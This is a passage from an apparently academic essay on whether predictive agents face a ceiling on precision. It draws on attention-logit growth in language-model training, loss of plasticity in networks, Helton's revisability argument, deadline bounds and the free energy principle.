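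*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) gives the clearest report of precision growing with scale. It describes a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The model has learned factors that multiply the attention logits, so they are literally inverse temperatures. These factors grew excessively in longer runs and larger models, and sudden rises in the training loss followed. The engineers normalised the queries and keys, but the remaining learned factors could still grow and compound one another. In the released model, they kept one factor per attention head (a unit that computes its own set of weights) and added a penalty that shrinks the factor. They left out another change, meant to break the feedback behind the growth, because it stabilised training but lowered accuracy.

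Training methods, as well as model size, can cause logits to grow. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) attributes persistent logit growth in a 7-billion-parameter model to an interaction between the optimiser, Muon, and the normalisation. Muon updates all the heads of a layer together, but the normalisation controlled only their combined size, so a few heads could grow to dominate. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) checked its own, smaller models for this kind of explosion and ruled it out.

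Some engineers cap attention logits directly. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a trillion-parameter model trained with QK-Clip, which rescales a head's query and key weights after an update if the head's largest logit exceeds a threshold. The two scaling factors have a product of η, so every logit in that head is multiplied by η. If the largest logit is 400 and the threshold is 100, η is 0.25, and the program can halve both sets of weights. The team reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss. *Motif 3* (2026) uses the same method, with a threshold of 100 for most of training and 200 for texts of 256,000 tokens.

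Training can still become unstable with QK-Clip. The Kimi Team had found normalisation inadequate for their model because it seemed incompatible with the model's compressed memory of earlier tokens. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *QK-Normed MLA* that normalisation can work with this kind of memory, and compare it with clipping in models of 400 million parameters. Normalisation gave a lower loss throughout training and raised the average score on language tests from 44.75% to 46.33%. With a deliberately excessive learning rate, the clipped model failed at step 884 while the normalised one kept learning. *Musec* (2026) also found that clipping failed in two of three small models at the largest learning rate it tried. Han and colleagues caution that their models are too small to show what would happen at the largest scales.

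Lower numerical precision gives another reason for a cap. *DriveZero* (2026) converted a vision model for driving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. With normalisation, the largest logit was 5,125 and the average error from the conversion was 0.032. With a cap of 1,000 on the logits, the error was 0.004.

These caps do little to limit how sharp attention can be. If one logit exceeds another by 100, the first token gets about 10^43 times the weight of the second, which is close enough to certainty for any practical purpose. Large logits are also harmless in some models. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured logits of about 4,800 in the widely used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they barely changed with further training. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* also found stable runs with large logits, and concludes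 that stability depends on how strongly the logits react to small changes in the layer's input.

Attention logits are therefore better evidence about whether a machine can operate at a large inverse temperature than about how sure an agent should be. The softmax does not stop them from growing, and when they grew without control, the training run usually failed. *Learning Less Is More* argues that a model learns less well from its training text when its upper layers concentrate their attention before the lower layers have learned useful features. This objection to sharp attention is closer to the problem of overprecision than the failure of training runs is.

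### When a network stops learning

An agent with very high prior precision learns slowly from new evidence, and large networks can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to distinguish two new kinds of object in photographs. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% near the start to 77% by the end, about the same as a linear model's. The network's weights grew, and many of its units stopped responding to any input. Continually resetting a small fraction of its least useful units preserved its ability to learn, and a penalty on large weights also helped.

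The decline here is in accuracy on new tasks, and the network stores no precision that could explain it. An agent that assumes a constant world learns more slowly as its evidence accumulates. In the network, by contrast, a unit that no longer responds to any input passes no error signal to the weights that feed it, so new evidence can't revise them. The effect is like that of a belief with infinite prior precision, although the network has not accumulated any certainty.

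The two problems also call for different remedies. An agent with excessive prior precision can recover by raising its estimate of volatility, which raises its learning rate. A higher learning rate would not help a unit that has stopped responding, because the rate would be multiplying a signal of zero. More recently, Baskakovs and colleagues used shuffled labels to test relearning in a network that does store precisions, and the network kept recovering without any resets. But it faced only 47 changes, always among the same ten kinds of clothing, so the experiment can't show whether such a network would still be learning after 2,000 tasks.

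## Do the costs set a ceiling, or only make high precision unwise?

Too much precision can make an agent learn slowly, treat noise as signal or become confident in something false. These problems might make it impossible to be a predictive agent at very high precision, or they might only make such an agent perform badly. The strongest argument for a ceiling is that being a predictive agent requires being able to revise beliefs. This counts against infinite prior precision but not against any finite value. To set a numerical limit, the argument must also specify how quickly the agent has to revise its beliefs, and that limit rises as the agent's sensors get faster or better.

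### The argument from revisability

Philosophers have made a similar argument about people. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues that a state of mind a person can't revise in response to strong counter-evidence isn't a belief but something else, such as a supposition or a pretence. Her premises are that anyone with strong enough evidence against a belief has a rational obligation to revise it, and that people can have such an obligation only if they can meet it with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have. Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, defends a similar requirement that believers be able to respond to evidence by rationally updating.

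Applied to predictive agents, the argument runs:

1. A predictive agent must be able to revise its beliefs about the world in response to evidence.
2. Evidence can revise a belief only if the prediction error has a precision weight above zero.
3. If sensory precision is finite, the weight is above zero only if prior precision is finite.

So an agent with finite sensory precision must also have finite prior precision.

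A predictive agent by definition perceives and learns, which supports the first premise without relying on Helton's account of human belief. That account doesn't automatically apply to the probability distributions that an artificial agent stores. *When the interoceptive and conceptual clash* supports the second premise by explaining that an agent can ignore an error unless the error has enough precision weight to make the agent change its beliefs or act. The third premise is arithmetic, because the weight is the sensory precision divided by the sum of the two precisions.

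The three premises imply that prior precision must be finite, but they don't set a maximum. For any finite precision, there could be a more precise agent that satisfies all three premises.

Helton counts weakening a belief as revising it. If an agent's prior precision is enormous but finite, a surprising reading still weakens its belief slightly, because it lowers the probability density that the agent gives its old estimate. Helton requires only that the agent be able to revise its beliefs, not that it be strongly inclined to, so her view allows extreme stubbornness.

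An agent with very high but finite prior precision adapts slowly rather than not at all. *A Computational Theory of Mindfulness Based Cognitive Therapy* points out that the posterior is always a compromise between the prior and the new information. *Modeling and controlling the body in maladaptive ways* therefore overstates the effect when it describes very high prior precision as making inference rigid and incapable of adapting to change.

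The argument also doesn't directly limit sensory precision, because raising it increases the weight on new evidence. However, an infinitely precise reading would leave the agent with an infinitely precise belief. The agent could revise that belief later only if it assumed the temperature could drift between readings. The argument doesn't address policy precision.

### Adding a deadline

An agent that needs a million years to change its mind hardly seems able to revise its beliefs. We can strengthen the first premise by requiring the agent to move at least a fraction f of the way to new evidence within n observations. If every reading has the same precision and points to the same new value, then after n readings

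fraction moved = (n × sensory precision) ÷ (prior precision + n × sensory precision)

For this to be at least f,

prior precision ≤ n × sensory precision × (1 − f) ÷ f

An agent that must move halfway within 100 readings, each with a precision of 1, can therefore have a prior precision of at most 100. The limit changes with each of the three settings:

| Readings before the deadline | Sensory precision | Fraction to move | Highest prior precision |
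|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.9 | 11 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 100,000 |

The limit on prior precision rises in proportion to how often the agent takes readings and how precise each reading is. If the deadline is 100 minutes, an agent that takes ten readings a minute instead of one can have ten times the prior precision, as long as the errors of the readings stay independent. A thermometer with half the scatter has four times the precision, so it raises the limit fourfold.

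The deadline limits only the ratio of prior precision to sensory precision. If a programmer multiplies both by a million, the agent moves as far as before and still meets the deadline. The absolute level of precision is limited only if the sensory precision must also be calibrated, and then the limit depends on how noisy the readings actually are.

An agent that meets one deadline may miss the next. If it assumes a constant temperature and starts with a precision of 100, it has a precision of 200 after 100 readings of precision 1, so it needs 200 more readings to move halfway again. If it instead assumes a little drift, its learning rate settles at a constant value. That rate must be at least 0.0069 for the agent to move halfway within 100 readings, which limits the precision of its belief to about 145 after each reading.

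The deadline comes from the agent's task. If the pipes in a building freeze two hours after the heating fails, the agent has to notice the failure within two hours. An agent that monitors the temperature of a deep cave might have years. So an agent that misses its deadline has failed at its task but may still be a predictive agent.

A defender could propose a deadline that applies to every agent, such as the end of its existence, but this limit also rises with scale. An agent that can't move halfway to new evidence in its lifetime arguably can't revise its beliefs in any useful sense. An agent that runs for ten years and takes a million independent readings a second could have a prior precision of about 3 × 10^14 times its sensory precision and still move halfway.

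A stricter universal deadline would exclude systems we would normally count as predictive agents. Helton faces a similar choice about human belief and rejects any theory that implies people have few or no beliefs.

### Costs without a ceiling

On the rival view, the costs give a designer a reason to avoid high precision but don't make it impossible. They affect agents that need to learn. If a room always stays at 20 °C, an agent that expects 20 °C with a prior precision of 10^12 loses nothing by ignoring its thermometer. If the temperature changes, the agent makes large errors for a long time, but its penalty on the logarithmic score is finite at any finite precision.

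Training or natural selection could make overprecise agents rare without making them impossible. Suppose a manufacturer builds 900 agents with prior precisions spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to a million, and scraps every agent that can't move halfway to new evidence within 100 readings of precision 1. About 300 agents survive, none with a prior precision above 100. The scrapped agents also perceived and learned, only too slowly for the test, so 100 isn't a limit on predictive agents, though someone who examined only the survivors might think it was. If the manufacturer had allowed 10,000 readings, about 600 agents would have passed.

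Computational models of psychiatric disorders fit the prudential view better than the constitutive one. *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference* attributes delusions to excessive prior precision, hallucinations to excessive or noisy sensory precision, and disrupted attention and updating to a failure to adjust precision to the context. *Active inference, morphogenesis, and computational psychiatry* calls correct regulation of precision the key to successful inference, and describes psychiatric disorders as disorders of inference. A person with a delusion still perceives, learns and acts, so these models treat badly set precision as a fault in an agent that continues to exist.

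Delusions also give a reason to doubt the first premise. *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (Flores 2021) describes how some philosophers take delusions to be beliefs that don't respond to evidence, and conclude that belief doesn't require responsiveness. A defender of the premise can reply that patients still have the capacity to respond, but something, such as a strong motive to keep the belief, prevents them from using it. This reply defends the premise but doesn't support a numerical ceiling, because if an unused capacity is enough, an agent can count as able to revise its beliefs even if it almost never does.

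### Arguments from survival

Another defense of a ceiling is that a system can't persist unless it keeps its precision well tuned. This argument draws on the free energy principle, the general theory behind active inference. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) presents the principle as a mathematical account of existence, covering both how a system persists and what gives it its particular character. Systems that persist tend to return to a limited set of characteristic states, so they look as if they have beliefs and act to avoid surprise. Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff describe survival under the principle as continuously updating beliefs about the causes of observations. If extreme precision stops this updating, it might seem that no extremely precise agent could survive.

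Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2019) come close to this argument in *The feeling of grip*. They propose that agents tune their precision by tracking how fast they reduce prediction errors. An agent should become more confident in its policies when its errors fall faster than expected, and less confident when they rise rapidly. An agent that fails to tune its confidence may persist with an unsuccessful activity and neglect a more pressing need.

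Kiverstein and colleagues also argue that an agent would eventually stop existing unless it expected to pursue policies that reduce expected free energy. This claim restricts which policies the agent can favour, but not how strongly it can favour them. In a stable environment, an agent could choose the right policies with enormous policy precision and survive.

Miller, Albarracin and colleagues (2022), in *Resilience and active inference*, accept that overly precise agents can survive, but only in environments with low volatility. They treat high precision as a kind of inertia that helps an agent withstand disturbances. Some high precision is essential, because an animal has to hold its body temperature close to a set point. An agent can also look for surroundings that suit its beliefs. Their example is people who are certain the Earth is flat and spend their time with others who agree.

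They warn of a "bad bootstrap", in which an agent learns its habits from its own past behaviour and becomes too sure of them. If the world then changes, the agent can't respond well. They recommend lower precision for high-level beliefs so that alternatives can compete, but they don't derive a maximum.

In *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems*, Albarracin and Sakthivadivel (2025) work out what happens as precision goes to infinity. They consider a system that follows an expected path with random fluctuations, and treat the probability distribution over its paths as the system's belief about itself. The precision of this belief is the inverse of a measure of the fluctuations. As precision rises, large departures from the expected path become exponentially less likely. In the limit the system never leaves that path, so infinite precision in this sense makes the system perfectly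 stable instead of destroying it.

That stability depends on the environment. Albarracin and Sakthivadivel argue that a system needs an accurate model of its surroundings to sustain very precise beliefs about itself. If the surroundings change too much, the system drifts off its path and has to adopt a new one. They therefore expect adaptive systems to do better with lower precision, and contrast a rigid, tough stone with a vulnerable but flexible human. But precision here measures how little a system fluctuates, which applies to stones as well as agents, so we can't infer from it how much weight a predictive agent may give its prior beliefs.

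Deriving a ceiling from the free energy principle raises a more general problem. Miller and colleagues call the principle a tautology with profound consequences. Albarracin and Sakthivadivel also call it a tautology, and note that it starts from the assumption that the system is a "thing". According to *As One and Many* (2024), the principle is that any system with a stable boundary can be described as minimising free energy. An overprecise agent that lasts for a thousand years in a quiet room fits that description as well as a flexible one does.

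*Why I'm not into the free energy principle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the objection with an analogy from physics. Hamiltonian mechanics applies to every physical system, so it can't by itself imply that stars burn hydrogen, a specific fact that could have been otherwise. A limit on precision would also have to come from specific facts, such as how fast the agent's environment changes and how soon the agent must respond. The deadline bound follows from those facts whether or not the free energy principle is true.

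Robertson and colleagues say some critics commit a "literalist fallacy" when they conclude that the principle is merely a useful instrument. Even if Robertson and colleagues are right that it describes real processes, it covers every persisting system, so it can't set a particular maximum precision for some of them.

### Five hard cases

Developers often deploy a language model with frozen weights, so nothing it reads changes its parameters. In this respect, the parameters resemble beliefs with infinite prior precision. But the model can still revise its predictions within a conversation, such as when a user mentions that a meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday. The first premise therefore fails if it requires that the agent can revise every parameter, but holds if it requires only that the agent can revise its predictions about the world.

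Under Helton's condition about existing mechanisms, the possibility of retraining doesn't make a deployed model's weights revisable, because the model can't retrain itself. It can already adapt to the conversation, though. A defender of the ceiling can object that real learning should outlast the conversation, but that would require memory and wouldn't limit precision. If the model also acts on its predictions, it counts as a predictive agent for as long as it can use its context. A system that handled every input separately and kept nothing would perceive without learning, whatever its precision.

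An agent in a noise-free simulation can have justified precision without limit, because its errors can be zero. It can also adapt to a change by a deadline. Suppose its prior precision and sensory precision are both 10^30, and the programmer raises the simulated temperature by one degree. The agent gives the next reading a weight of one half, so its estimate rises by half a degree at once. If it had 100 readings to move that far, its prior precision could be as high as 10^32.

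At infinite precision, the second premise is open to dispute. Helton counts people as trivially able to revise a belief if there could never be evidence against it, such as the belief that nothing is both round and square. She also allows that an omniscient being could have beliefs. If no counter-evidence is possible, an agent can meet the requirement with a precision weight of zero. A defender can answer that the simulation's rules could change, so the agent lacks counter-evidence only by chance. Helton would then require the agent to be disposed to revise its belief if the evidence arrived, and an infinitely precise agent would not revise it. The agent therefore clearly counts as predictive at any finite precision, but at infinite precision it counts only if there could never be evidence against its beliefs.

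Designers can also set precision directly. *How light reshapes the mind*, which models the effects of indoor lighting, calculates policy precision from a formula based on arousal and the time of day. It sets the precision of the agent's observations from the light level at the start and then keeps it fixed. Novicky and colleagues similarly prevented their agent from learning its precisions. Agents like these can still revise their beliefs about hidden states, so all three premises hold. But they don't choose their precision to match their errors, which the argument from irreducible noise separately assumes.

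A number that no evidence can change still counts as precision, because the agent uses it in exactly the same equations as it would use an estimate of reliability. A defender might say that it shouldn't count because it isn't such an estimate, but they would then also have to deny that a badly designed agent can be overprecise. For example, an agent whose designer sets its sensory precision a million times too high is still a predictive agent, though a poorly calibrated one.

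If an agent can change its own settings, it could make its prior precision infinite, which would give every error zero weight. A separate alarm could still count large errors and restore a finite precision after ten in a row. Evidence would then revise the belief indirectly, contrary to the second premise. A defender of that premise can reply that the alarm is part of the agent's inference, so the agent as a whole was never infinitely sure. That seems right, but it means that an agent can store an infinite precision for one belief and still be able to revise it. Without an alarm or something similar, the agent could never use evidence to correct the belief, even if it had raised the precision by mistake.

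A brief spike in precision causes less trouble. Suppose the agent that has to move halfway within 100 readings becomes so precise during ten of them that it learns nothing, and then returns to its earlier precision. It has 90 useful readings left, so the highest prior precision it can have outside the spike falls from 100 to 90. The first premise fails during the spike only if the agent must be able to revise its beliefs at every moment. People still have beliefs while they sleep, so the agent remains a predictive agent during the spike, although a defender could insist on the stricter requirement. The spike could still be disastrous if the only warning of a fire arrived during it.

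Policy precision can rise sharply without blocking revision. Kiverstein and colleagues describe it as rising when an agent's actions have the expected results and falling when they don't. A momentary rise makes the agent choose its preferred policy more consistently, but doesn't reduce the weight it gives to what it observes next.

The last case is an agent that is extremely sure of one thing and ordinarily sure of everything else. Many active-inference agents are like this. *As One and Many* explains that their prior over preferred observations is usually immutable. An agent that can't revise this prior can reduce its free energy only by acting to make the prior come true. If the first premise requires every belief to be revisable, these agents violate it.

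Helton discusses a human counterpart, Sheryl, who can't give up the idea that the farmers' market is on Fridays, despite good evidence against it. Helton concludes that this idea isn't a belief, even though Sheryl sincerely asserts it, acts on it and reasons from it. But Sheryl can still have other beliefs. So a defender who follows Helton can deny that an agent's fixed prior is a belief, but can't conclude from this that the agent isn't predictive.

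One fixed prior can still distort what an agent learns elsewhere. Suppose the thermometer agent is infinitely sure that the room is at 20 °C, but has an ordinary prior about whether its thermometer is biased. If the room is really at 25 °C and the thermometer is accurate, the agent gradually concludes that the thermometer reads five degrees too high. It then predicts the readings correctly but is still wrong about both the room and the thermometer. It is still a predictive agent, because it learned from its errors. It would stop being one if all its beliefs, including the one about the thermometer, were fixed and no alarm or other mechanism could let evidence change them.
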